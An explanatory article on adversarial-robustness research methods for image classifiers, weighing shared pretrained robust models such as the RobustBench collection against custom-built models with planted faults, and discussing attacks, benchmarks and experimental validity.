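# Testing on shared pretrained robust models or on custom-built ones: what each does to experimental validity

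## Target models, attacks and robust accuracy

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Research on it is mostly experimental. A researcher proposes a method for attacking, testing or defending networks, runs it on a trained network and reports how well it worked. This network is called the target model.

Researchers can download a pretrained robust model, which is a network that another group has trained to resist a stated kind of attack and then published. Or they can build a custom model, which they train or defend themselves for one study or one domain. The choice matters because the headline number in such a study depends on both the method and the target, and readers can't tell from that number alone how much each contributed.

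### Adversarial examples and threat models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed specifically to make a machine-learning system err. The definition needs a limit on what the attacker may do, because an attacker with no limits could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, and a network that then answered "dog" would be right.

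A threat model sets the limit by stating what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. A malware writer, for example, only wants a detector to classify a malicious program as harmless. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and look at the outputs.

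For images, researchers most often limit the change with the ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") norm, which is simply the largest change to any single value in the image. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

A common setting is ε = 8/255. Digital images store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and this setting lets the attacker change each number by at most 8, so 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Each change is small, but the attacker can change every number at once, and even a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public benchmark of robust models, uses this limit for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It relies on limits small enough that the correct label should stay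 the same.

Nobody claims that real attackers obey such a rule. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited, but defend it because it is precise enough to measure and because a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A network that succeeds under it may still fail under those conditions. The rule also does not fit some problems, such as malware, where the altered program must still do its harm and a cap on the size of the change does not ensure that.

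### Attacks, test generators and defences

An attack is a procedure that searches, within the threat model, for inputs on which the network fails. The one that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made central to the field is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works on the loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label y. Starting from a random point near the original image, it repeats the step

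$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The gradient ∇L gives, for each value in the image, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attack moves every value a fixed distance α in that direction, and Π then pulls back any value that has strayed outside the permitted range. An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step and stops.

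A defence is any change to a network, its training or its surroundings that is meant to make attacks fail. Some defences stop PGD only by making the gradient misleading, so the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who understands such a defence can change the loss function or use only the network's outputs. An attack designed against a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without adaptive attacks to have very little value.

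Software engineers approach the same problem as one of testing, and call such a method a test generator. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) explains that a test generator usually starts from a "seed" input whose correct label is known. It alters the seed and looks for cases where the network no longer predicts that label, on the assumption that the label still holds. Some generators alter pixels directly, and these mostly produce adversarial examples. Others alter a more compact description of the image, such as the curves in a vector drawing of a handwritten digit, and can move much further from the seed. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) adds that testing should reveal faults that developers can use to improve the model, and treats adversarial attacks as one way of doing this. Attacks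 and test generators therefore raise much the same question about which target model to choose.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly when nobody interferes. Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share that it classifies correctly under every alteration that the threat model allows. For n test images with labels yᵢ, a classifier f and a set Δ of allowed changes,

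$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, so an image counts as wrong if even one alteration produces a wrong answer.

Checking every possible alteration of an image is infeasible in practice. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack may mean either that no harmful alteration exists or that the search missed it.

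Suppose a network classifies 870 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 520 of them survive an attack. Its clean accuracy is 87% and its measured robust accuracy is 52%. If a second attack under the same threat model leaves only 500, the true robust accuracy is at most 50%, and the first attack overstated it by at least two percentage points. The true figure may be lower still, because the two attacks may fail on different images. If 20 of the 500 images that survive the second attack fall to the first, only 480 survive both, and the upper bound drops to 48%. This is why Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to record the worst result for each image across all the attacks they ran.

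Measured robust accuracy falls as attacks get stronger. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but only 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. A stronger attack can also lower the figure much further. Croce and colleagues tested a published defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, reduced this to 18.5%. They then reran one of the four attacks from 30 random starting points instead of one, which reduced it to 7.4%.

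Some methods instead prove a lower bound on robust accuracy by showing that no allowed alteration can change the network's answer on a given image. For networks not designed for such proofs, this bound is often far below the lowest accuracy an attack can produce. Most papers therefore report upper bounds, and a robust accuracy should always come with the name of the attack that produced it.

### Adversarial training and checkpoints

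The most dependable known way of making a network robust is adversarial training: at each step the trainer attacks the network as it currently stands, and then trains it to classify the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the alteration δ that produces the highest loss. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that loss.

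Adversarially training a robust target for a single study takes much more computation than ordinary training. With the seven attack steps used for CIFAR-10, each training step needs about eight gradient computations instead of one. Accuracy on unaltered images also falls. The larger CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training but 87.3% with adversarial training. The method can also fail. Some small networks trained against PGD ended up giving the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task well without an attacker.

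The alternative is to download a checkpoint, a file of the network's weights (the numbers set by training). To run it, a researcher also needs code for the architecture (how the layers fit together) and the exact steps for preparing the inputs, such as how to rescale the pixel values. Croce and colleagues found that small differences in these details make it slow to bring several groups' checkpoints into one framework, and they built their collection of models partly to remove that work. To find out how the network would have turned out with other data or a different architecture, a researcher has to train again.

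### The choice in its two forms

A researcher with a new attack or test generator has to decide which models to run it on, and this choice can greatly affect the results. Mądry and colleagues reported that, on handwritten digits, one-step FGSM cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from 99.2% to 6.4%, while an adversarially trained network kept 95.6% under an attack of the same kind and size. A paper that reported only the first result would make a weak attack look devastating. Ghamizi and colleagues list the lack of robust targets among their ten hazards of deep-learning testing because undefended models inflate an attack's success rate.

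If a new attack fails on a robust model, the model may be strong or the attack may have a bug. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise researchers to try any new attack on models that are known to be weak or have been deliberately weakened. Deliberately weakening a model is an early form of the planted fault, a flaw that experimenters put into a model so that they know what a test should find.

A researcher testing a new defence can use a published checkpoint as the baseline, or can adversarially train one on the same architecture and data as the defence. Ghamizi and colleagues say that a fair evaluation compares any new approach with basic adversarial training, which leaves open whether the researcher should train that baseline or use a published one. If the baseline is published, the robust accuracy to beat is the lowest that any valid attack has produced. Carlini and colleagues give the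 example of a defence that claimed 99% and that later work reduced to 80%, and say that subsequent papers should cite the 80%.

### What makes such an experiment valid

Arguments about the two options mostly concern validity, meaning whether a result supports the conclusion someone draws from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recommends the theory of validity as a common language for problems that machine-learning researchers have so far described piecemeal. The definitions here follow *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026), which takes them from the social sciences.

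Internal validity is the extent to which an experiment shows what caused a difference. If a new defence scores 55% and a downloaded baseline 50%, the defence may not be the cause, because the two networks may also differ in size, architecture or training data. Croce and colleagues flag models that used additional data because it gives them a clear advantage. König and colleagues describe the general trade-off for large general-purpose models. Experimenters who train their own (usually smaller) models control what varies, but may learn something that holds only for those models. Those who compare public models avoid the cost of training, but many things vary together and their effects cannot be separated from the data alone. This second problem is much milder when comparing attacks, because two attacks can be run on the same checkpoint, so that any difference comes from the attacks and their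 settings.

A measure has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A robust accuracy of 52% that a better attack would cut to 7% mostly measures the weakness of the first attack. Test generators have a similar problem. Riccio and Tonella had automatic checkers and 220 human assessors judge the output of five generators. The automatic checkers accepted 84% of the inputs as valid, meaning recognisable as something from the classifier's domain, but the original label was not always correct after the generator altered the input. If a generator has turned a 4 into a 9, a network that answers "9" is right, but the test counts it as a failure. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, found that invalid inputs can also falsely inflate coverage, a family of scores for how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network.

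A finding has external validity if it holds beyond the models in the experiment, for example on other architectures, or on malware when the experiment used photographs. For this purpose, one checkpoint is a sample of one, however many images the researcher runs through it. More images improve what König and colleagues call statistical validity, the reliability of an estimate from a limited sample. With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy of 52% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points as an estimate for new images of the same kind, so a two-point gap between defences is weak evidence that either is better.

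Other people also need to be able to repeat a result and compare their own with it. *Artifact Review and Badging*, a policy of the computing society ACM, calls a result reproducible if an independent group obtains it with the original materials, and replicable if the group obtains it with materials it developed independently. A published checkpoint makes reproduction far easier but helps much less with replication, which requires building another model. Agreement between laboratories also does not make a measure a good one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss part of what it is supposed to measure.

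## The case for testing on shared pretrained robust models

Researchers who prefer shared models argue that a method should be tested on a model hard enough to fool that success isn't automatic, and that others should already have measured its robustness. A public robust checkpoint can meet both conditions. It also lets anyone repeat the experiment and spares the researcher a long training run. Ghamizi and colleagues recommend such models to software engineers who study test generators, and Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench collection partly so that people could try new attacks on many networks.

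### Why undefended targets cannot rank strong attacks

RobustBench includes an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network for reference. According to Croce and colleagues, it classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but 0.00% under AutoAttack at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Ghamizi and colleagues found that PGD also reduced its accuracy to zero, so the two attacks look equally strong on this network. On an adversarially trained network, however, PGD left 55.4% of the images correctly classified and AutoAttack left 49.3%.

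The argument applies only to attacks that are already competent. One-step FGSM left the undefended network with 30.5% accuracy, so researchers can still use such a network to distinguish a weak attack from a strong one. They can also use it to rank attacks by running time or by the smallest change each one needs. They could shrink the permitted change until the network still classifies some images correctly, but the result would apply to a threat model that few other papers use.

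Test generators raise a related problem, because their users often retrain the network on the inputs it got wrong. Ghamizi and colleagues point out that this can improve a non-robust network more than a robust one. A large gain on a non-robust network may therefore reflect how much room it had to improve, and is weak evidence that the generator chose its inputs well.

The public collection also lets a researcher vary the difficulty of the test. Its defended CIFAR-10 networks range from 41.44% to 73.71% robust accuracy under the same threat model. If an attack beats its rivals on the weakest networks but not on the strongest, a single average would make its advantage look broader than it is.

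### Prior scrutiny and the record of new defences

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because establishing it would mean showing that no attack works. Confidence in a defence therefore has to come from serious attempts to break it. A new defence has usually faced only the attacks its designers ran. Researchers have also tuned existing attacks on existing defences, so there is a good chance those attacks will work poorly or fail on a new one.

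A small calculation shows why more attempts matter. Let p be the probability that a defence's claimed robustness is badly overstated, and let q be the probability that one serious evaluation would expose the flaw. If k independent evaluations fail to find one, then

$$P(\text{flawed} \mid k \text{ failures}) = \frac{p(1-q)^k}{p(1-q)^k + (1-p)}.$$

With the invented values p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the probability of a flaw falls from 80% to 67% after one failed attempt and to 11% after five. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent. Five groups that all run the same standard attack learn little more than one group would, so the variety of attempts matters more than their number.

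The record of new defences suggests that a high starting value of p was realistic. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are gradients that an attacker cannot use. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, and one of them was the method of Mądry and colleagues.

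Their techniques were fairly simple. Some defences contained a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The attackers ran that step normally but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Other defences altered the image at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws.

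In response, designers of later defences began to run adaptive attacks on their own work, but this did not solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they tested. The defences came from leading conferences, and most had come with some adaptive evaluation. They picked these cases for their teaching value, so the result is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. The 2018 result is closer to such an estimate because it covered the defences of one kind at one conference.

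Later measurements mostly agree with these two older studies. An early public ranking, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed 45 defended CIFAR-10 networks around late 2020. Four recent and apparently strong defences had a robust accuracy between 0.00% and 1.35%, although each classified at least 89% of unaltered images correctly. Two of the four came from papers at major conferences. The much older network of Mądry and colleagues still had a robust accuracy of 44.04% after three years of attacks, less than two points below the 45.8% in the original paper. The two measurements may not concern exactly the same weights, since clean accuracy also differs slightly, at 87.14% and 87.3%.

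A case from 2024 shows that the problem persists near the top of the ranking. MeanSparse adds an operation to a network after adversarial training. When its designers applied it to the leading CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. According to RobustBench, an attack that used BPDA to get around the added operation then reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below the score of the unmodified network. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, RobustBench lists 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the stronger attack, compared with 42.66% for the unmodified network. The stronger attack eliminated the whole apparent gain in both cases. The long scrutiny of the original network had not covered the added operation.

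Ghamizi and colleagues confined their experiments to images. They could have taken robust language models from the papers that proposed them, but judged that "their protocol quality and their validity would be lower" than with pretrained models that the community recognises and has evaluated. They also noted that few of the papers they studied went beyond images. Their objection is that the language models had received too little scrutiny, and it would apply equally to an image model that only one group had tested. This is a judgement, since they did not run the language experiment to see whether it would have misled them.

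This argument has two limits. First, a model in a public collection may have had little scrutiny. A famous checkpoint may have been tested against dozens of attacks, while a recent entry may have been tested against little besides AutoAttack. Second, scrutiny covers only the threat model that people tested. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks trained to resist small ℓ∞ changes classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image corruption, but a test generator that produces fog would fool these three networks more easily than the ordinary one.

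### How RobustBench admits and evaluates models

RobustBench is a public ranking and a library of downloadable models. Its maintainers, Croce and colleagues, want to evaluate every entry with the same test, but no fixed test works against every possible defence. They therefore accept only classifiers that meet three restrictions, chosen to exclude designs that stop standard attacks without improving robustness.

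The classifier must generally have nonzero gradients with respect to its input. A defence that rounds each pixel to a few coarse levels breaks this rule, since a tiny change to the image usually leaves the rounded version unchanged. A gradient-based attack then has no direction to follow, and attacks that use no gradients are usually weaker. BPDA can get around the rounding, but an attacker has to adapt it to each defence, which makes it hard to standardise. Croce and colleagues thought the rule excluded little of value, because they knew of no competitive defence that relied only on zero gradients.

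The classifier must also be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same image. A network that adds random noise may answer correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so "correct under every allowed alteration" no longer has a single meaning. The noise also makes gradient estimates unreliable. Averaging over random draws often helps the attacker, but Tramèr and colleagues had shown that it is not always enough. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can bring real robustness, and some methods use it to prove guarantees, but they exclude randomized classifiers because their test can't reliably measure that robustness.

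The third restriction forbids an optimisation loop when the classifier makes a prediction. Some defences solve a small search problem for each image before classifying it, for example to find a cleaner version of the image. To get the gradient of such a system, an attacker has to trace it back through every step of the search, which is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation. Evaluators usually have to design a special loss function for each of these defences.

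Croce and colleagues concede that the restrictions may bias the ranking and promise to lift them if reliable standard tests for the excluded designs appear. For now, the collection has few suitable targets for researchers studying randomised defences or defences that run a search at prediction time.

An entry also needs a public paper and a checkpoint, though its owners may share the checkpoint with the maintainers privately. The maintainers can temporarily list a model without its checkpoint, but they mark the result as unverified and may remove it later.

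The standard evaluation is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in this order:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, which is the usual loss for training classifiers.
2. The same version of PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which the next paragraph explains.
3. A targeted version of FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will turn the network's answer into a chosen wrong one.
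4. Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. Misleading gradients can't stop it.

The loss in the second attack deals with a weakness of the first. Logits are the raw scores that a network gives each class before it converts them to probabilities. If a network multiplies all its logits by a large number, its answers stay the same, but the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can shrink almost to nothing. In its basic form, the difference of logits ratio is

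$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and the bottom line is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by ten changes the top and bottom equally, so the ratio stays the same. The loss becomes positive as soon as some wrong class outscores the correct one.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and colleagues illustrate this with 50 images and the first two attacks. The network classified 46 of the images correctly before any attack. The first attack fooled it on 19 of these, and the second fooled it on one of the remaining 27, which left 26 correct, or 52% of the 50. Ordinary PGD left 58% correct on the same images. Fifty images are too few for a good estimate, and the ranking lists this network at 59.53%, based on the full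 evaluation.

The RobustBench maintainers evaluate the submitted weights independently of the people who built the model. For example, one 2020 paper reported 58% robust accuracy for its network, but RobustBench lists 53.42% under AutoAttack. A reader who compared a new attack's result with the paper's figure would credit the new attack with a reduction of more than four points that AutoAttack had already achieved.

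AutoAttack's result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the software prints a warning in some cases where the result may be unreliable. Anyone may submit the result of a stronger attack, including one designed for a single defence. The ranking shows AutoAttack's figure in one column and the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation in another, headed "Best known robust accuracy". MeanSparse's 73.10% appears in the second column.

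RobustBench's downloadable model zoo contains the checkpoints whose owners agreed to publication, along with the code for each architecture and its input preparation. The ranking includes somewhat more models than the zoo because some owners kept their weights private and the maintainers had not yet added others.

### The collection in 2021 and 2026

Croce and colleagues reported 89 entries in the zoo and 127 in the rankings in 2021, and their documentation for the zoo listed 206 entries by May 2026. These totals overstate the number of different networks, because some networks appear in more than one table and the 2026 lists include undefended models for reference. Even so, 162 of the 206 entries are defended models for the two kinds of attack that the zoo covers. The table below gives the 2021 counts beside the more recent ones.

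| Images and threat model | Zoo entries, 2021 | Zoo entries, May 2026 | Highest robust accuracy, May 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 | 39 | 76 | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 | 17 | 21 | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-10, common corruptions | 7 | 17 | 92.78% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 | 14 | 38 | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, common corruptions | 2 | 12 | 71.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ changes up to 4/255 | 5 | 30 | 59.68% |
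| ImageNet, common corruptions | 5 | 12 | 67.55% |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a bound on it limits the total size of an alteration, whereas an ℓ∞ bound limits the change to each value. Common corruptions are effects such as noise, blur and fog, and involve no attacker. In the rows for common corruptions, "robust accuracy" means average accuracy on the corrupted images, so those rows are not comparable with the others.

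The 2021 zoo consisted entirely of ResNets and WideResNets, two related families of convolutional network. This is still nearly true for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, where all but three of the 76 entries build on such networks and the leader is a WideResNet. The other three are vision transformers, which use the kind of architecture behind modern language models. The ImageNet entries have changed more. The top sixteen are all transformers, ConvNeXts (a more recent convolutional design) or a combination of the two, and the leader is a transformer called Swin-L.

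It is less clear whether anyone still maintains the collection. Its documentation describes the ranking as actively maintained but does not date the claim, and the newest papers in the May 2026 lists are from 2024. The last recorded change to Croce and colleagues' code repository was in about March 2025, but that data is from around August 2025 and may miss later work. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of robustbench*, an outside index of software releases, dates the latest tagged version to about 2023. Together, these signs suggest that the collection is still usable but no longer grows quickly.

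As a shared checkpoint ages, it keeps the benefit of past scrutiny and may gain more, but Ghamizi and colleagues warn that results on outdated models can give a false sense of a method's effectiveness. In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network in the ranking scored 65.87%, almost eight points below the leader in May 2026. A researcher who calls a target "state of the art" because it leads the ranking should check whether stronger networks have appeared elsewhere since 2024.

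### Rerunning an experiment on the same weights

With a shared checkpoint, anyone who doubts a result can repeat the experiment on the same network. Loading a model from RobustBench takes two lines of code, which name the model, the dataset and the threat model, and a single command repeats the standard evaluation. If the original team never released the network it trained, a sceptic has to train another one. If the two results then differ, it is hard to tell whether the attack or the network is responsible.

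Shared weights alone are not enough, because the code around them also affects the result. Croce and colleagues warn that ImageNet figures may vary slightly with the version of the supporting software. In May 2022 the maintainers found that their evaluation was resizing and cropping corrupted ImageNet images that were already the right size, and correcting this swapped the top two entries. The release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms describe an earlier mistake in which the code for one CIFAR-100 model left out a rescaling of the input, making the model look less accurate than it was.

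A mistake in shared code affects everyone who uses it, but many people can notice it, and one correction fixes it for all of them. A similar mistake in one team's private code could go unnoticed forever.

Access can also fail, because the zoo stores many of its weights on Google Drive and, according to its documentation, automatic downloads may not work with the older stable version. A careful researcher will therefore report the model's identifier and the software version, and keep a copy of the weights where the licence allows it. The default is the permissive MIT licence, but some model owners have chosen their own terms.

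### The cost of a robust target

Training a custom robust model takes several times as much computation per step as standard training, and matching the strongest public models also takes far more data. According to RobustBench, the leading CIFAR-10 network trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 itself. Few groups would train on that scale just to test a new attack.

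Some training methods need less compute, but the resulting networks are usually easier to fool. A 2020 method designed for fast adversarial training reaches 43.21% in the CIFAR-10 list, some thirty points below the leader, although its network is also much smaller. Ghamizi and colleagues also warn that badly chosen training settings produce models with more faults, which makes a test method look better than it is. A team mainly interested in its attack has little reason to spend weeks tuning the target, and it benefits if the target is weak.

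Downloading models takes so little time and computing that a team can also use several targets. Ghamizi and colleagues used six pretrained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, five of them defended. With the same resources, they might have trained one or two networks of their own. A result on six models is better evidence of a general effect than a result on one, but how much better depends on how different the models are. Most of the CIFAR-10 entries use the same photographs and closely related architectures, and the strongest have long been variants of adversarial training, so six of them provide less evidence than six unrelated defences would.

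## The case for building a model for the experiment

A downloaded robust model has a history of attacks by other researchers, but nobody has a complete list of its faults. If a new test generator exposes a hundred failures in it, the researcher can't tell how many it missed. The people who trained the model also chose its architecture, data and threat model, which may not suit the new question. Researchers who build their own model give up that history of attacks in return for control over its faults and these design choices.

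### Planting a fault to know the answer

Experimenters who build their own model can plant a chosen fault in it, run the test method and count how often the method exposes the fault. A miss is then evidence against the method, whereas finding nothing in a shared pretrained model could also mean that there was no fault to find.

The most reliable way to plant a fault in a model is to build the fault from known parts. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023), researchers combined a classifier that detects smiles with one that detects arched eyebrows, so that the eyebrows affected the smile prediction. This is a spurious correlation, meaning that the classifier relies on a feature unrelated to the right answer. Using their detection method, they found a link between the two features in the combined classifier but not in the original smile classifier.

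More often, experimenters try to plant a fault through training, which may not produce the one they wanted. Controlling the training data makes the result easier to check. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) provides about 152,000 computer-generated photographs of dogs, with breeds deliberately tied to backgrounds. A researcher who trains a network on these images knows which false cue it could have learned, and can check whether it did by testing it on the same breeds against other backgrounds.

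Planted faults are especially useful for testing verifiers, the programs that try to prove a network robust. If a buggy verifier reports a false proof and no attack finds a counterexample, nobody notices the mistake. In the 2023 edition of an annual competition, for example, a verifier called Marabou reported that it had proved every instance in one benchmark, and no competitor could refute the result. The proofs later turned out to be invalid because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

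Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, dealt with this by training 26 networks that contain 206 planted counterexamples. For half of the images x₀, they picked a random allowed change δ and a random wrong label y′. They then trained the network so that

$$f_{y'}(x_0+\delta) \ge f_y(x_0+\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where f gives the network's score for each class and y is the correct label. At the same time they used adversarial training to make the network resist attacks everywhere else, so that a verifier could not find the counterexample with a quick run of PGD.

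The model must misclassify the planted point, but attacks must struggle to find it, and these two goals conflict. Attacks found the point more easily when the wrong class scored far above the right one, so Zhou and colleagues limited the gap. They also trained on attack results from several recent rounds, because training only on the latest results tended to undo earlier progress. They then ran a stronger attack and discarded every counterexample it found. Half of the images had no planted counterexample, so developers couldn't assume that every property was false.

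The networks exposed bugs in three leading verifiers, Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. The α,β-CROWN team later proposed a version of the benchmark for *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Every instance in that version contains a counterexample, so a verdict of "safe" probably means that the verifier has a bug. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that elsewhere in the competition the organisers generally don't know the right answers beforehand. A verifier gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but a false proof escapes the penalty if no other verifier produces a valid counterexample.

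Researchers can test attacks in the same way. Zhou and colleagues mention work by Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), who planted adversarial examples to identify weak attacks. In both uses, it hardly matters whether the network resembles deployed ones, because a verifier that "proves" a false claim is faulty whichever network it was tested on. Realism matters more for a test generator, since its users want to know whether it will find the faults that ordinary training produces.

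### Eight planted faults and a test generator

*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) used both custom models and public robust ones. Its test generator makes visible changes to images, such as moving an object or altering its colour. It makes them with BigGAN, a network that produces a new picture of a requested class from random numbers. The early layers of such a network mostly control large features of the scene, and the later ones control details. Dunn and colleagues therefore added small changes to the outputs of the first six of BigGAN's 18 layers, and limited the total size of these changes so that the picture would still show the same kind of object.

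A test starts with a generated image that the target classifies correctly, for example as a palace. The generator then adjusts p to reduce the loss

$$L(p) = \max_{y \ne t} f_y(x_p) - f_t(x_p) + c,$$

where x_p is the altered image, t is a chosen wrong class such as "castle", and c is a required margin of confidence. Once the loss falls below zero, the target prefers "castle" to every other class by more than c. If the picture still shows a palace, the target has failed. In an earlier study by the same team, people judged that about 80% of such images kept their original label.

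To plant a fault, Dunn and colleagues retrained a classifier on several hundred hand-picked photographs, some with deliberately wrong labels. For instance, they labelled castles and palaces "palace" under a clear sky and "castle" under a cloudy one. They then used two small sets of held-out images, one that followed the false rule and one that reversed it, to check that the network had learned the rule. They did this for eight faults and generated 200 tests for each, half in each direction.

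The researchers then compared each altered image with its starting image by eye. They counted the test as revealing the fault if the relevant feature had visibly changed in the expected direction, for example if the sky clouded over as a palace became a "castle".

| Classes | Irrelevant feature that separates them | Tests that revealed the fault, from first class to second | From second class to first |
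|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wolf, husky | Snow or grass | 68% | 36% |
| Palace, castle | Clear or cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Screen, monitor | Switched on or off | 48% | 32% |
| Screwdriver, ballpoint pen | Direction of slope | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug, cup | Handle on right or left | 15% | 16% |
| Alp, volcano | Strong or weak colour | 94% | 88% |
| German shepherd, golden retriever | Tongue in or out | 25% | 34% |
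| Orange, lemon | Leaves or no leaves | 69% | 11% |

The sixteen percentages average about 44%, but the spread from 9% to 94% is more informative. Dunn and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low figures: the network may have learned another cue that coincided with the intended one, or BigGAN may be bad at producing the change. The second reason probably explains the oranges and lemons, since BigGAN could easily remove leaves from around an orange but rarely added them around a lemon. Publishing the accuracy on the two held-out sets beside each percentage would help distinguish the explanations, because it shows how strongly each network relies on the false cue.

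The count also needs a baseline. Some skies would grow cloudier between "palace" and "castle" even if the network had no planted fault, since castles may appear under cloudy skies more often in the generator's training data. If this happened in 20% of tests on the network before its biased training, the 67% figure would be less impressive. Dunn and colleagues ran the same pairs of classes on an ordinary network and saw no such simple pattern in its failures, but they give no percentage for comparison. They also judged the images themselves, knowing which feature to look for, and acknowledge that this was partly subjective.

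They put the corresponding figure for existing methods at zero. This is right for tests limited to tiny pixel changes, which can't make a sky cloudy, though it follows from counting only visible changes. They extend the claim to tests that apply one fixed visible change, which seems too strong. A test that removes the colour from a photograph of an Alp should expose the Alp and volcano fault, which had the highest detection rates.

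### What the public robust models added

All eight faults follow rules a person can state. Dunn and colleagues expect most natural faults to be harder to describe, because nothing makes a network use the features that people use. When they ran the generator on EfficientNet-B4, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, they got at least 200 failures for each pair of classes, but no simple rule explained the failures. This left open whether the generator was finding new faults or the ones that pixel attacks already expose.

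Dunn and colleagues tested whether their generator finds different faults from pixel changes by using two published ResNet50 networks that other groups had adversarially trained against pixel changes. They reasoned that this training largely repairs sensitivity to such changes, so it should help about equally against both methods if both exposed the same faults. The robust networks correctly classified 56% and 53% of the images in pixel tests made for EfficientNet-B4, but only 27% and 24% in the new tests. Dunn and colleagues concluded that their generator finds a different kind of fault.

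The planted faults could not have supported this conclusion, because Dunn and colleagues had chosen them to be visible. A failure on the public networks is also better evidence that the method matters in practice, since the team did not plant it. But only the custom networks allowed the team to measure how often the generator finds a known fault.

One of several reasons to doubt the inference from the public networks is that about a fifth of the new images may no longer show the original class, in which case a robust network that rejects the old label is right. This objection alone doesn't overturn the result. If 20% of the images had changed class and the robust networks never gave the old label on them, their accuracy on the remaining images would be 34% and 30%, still more than 20 points below their accuracy on pixel tests.

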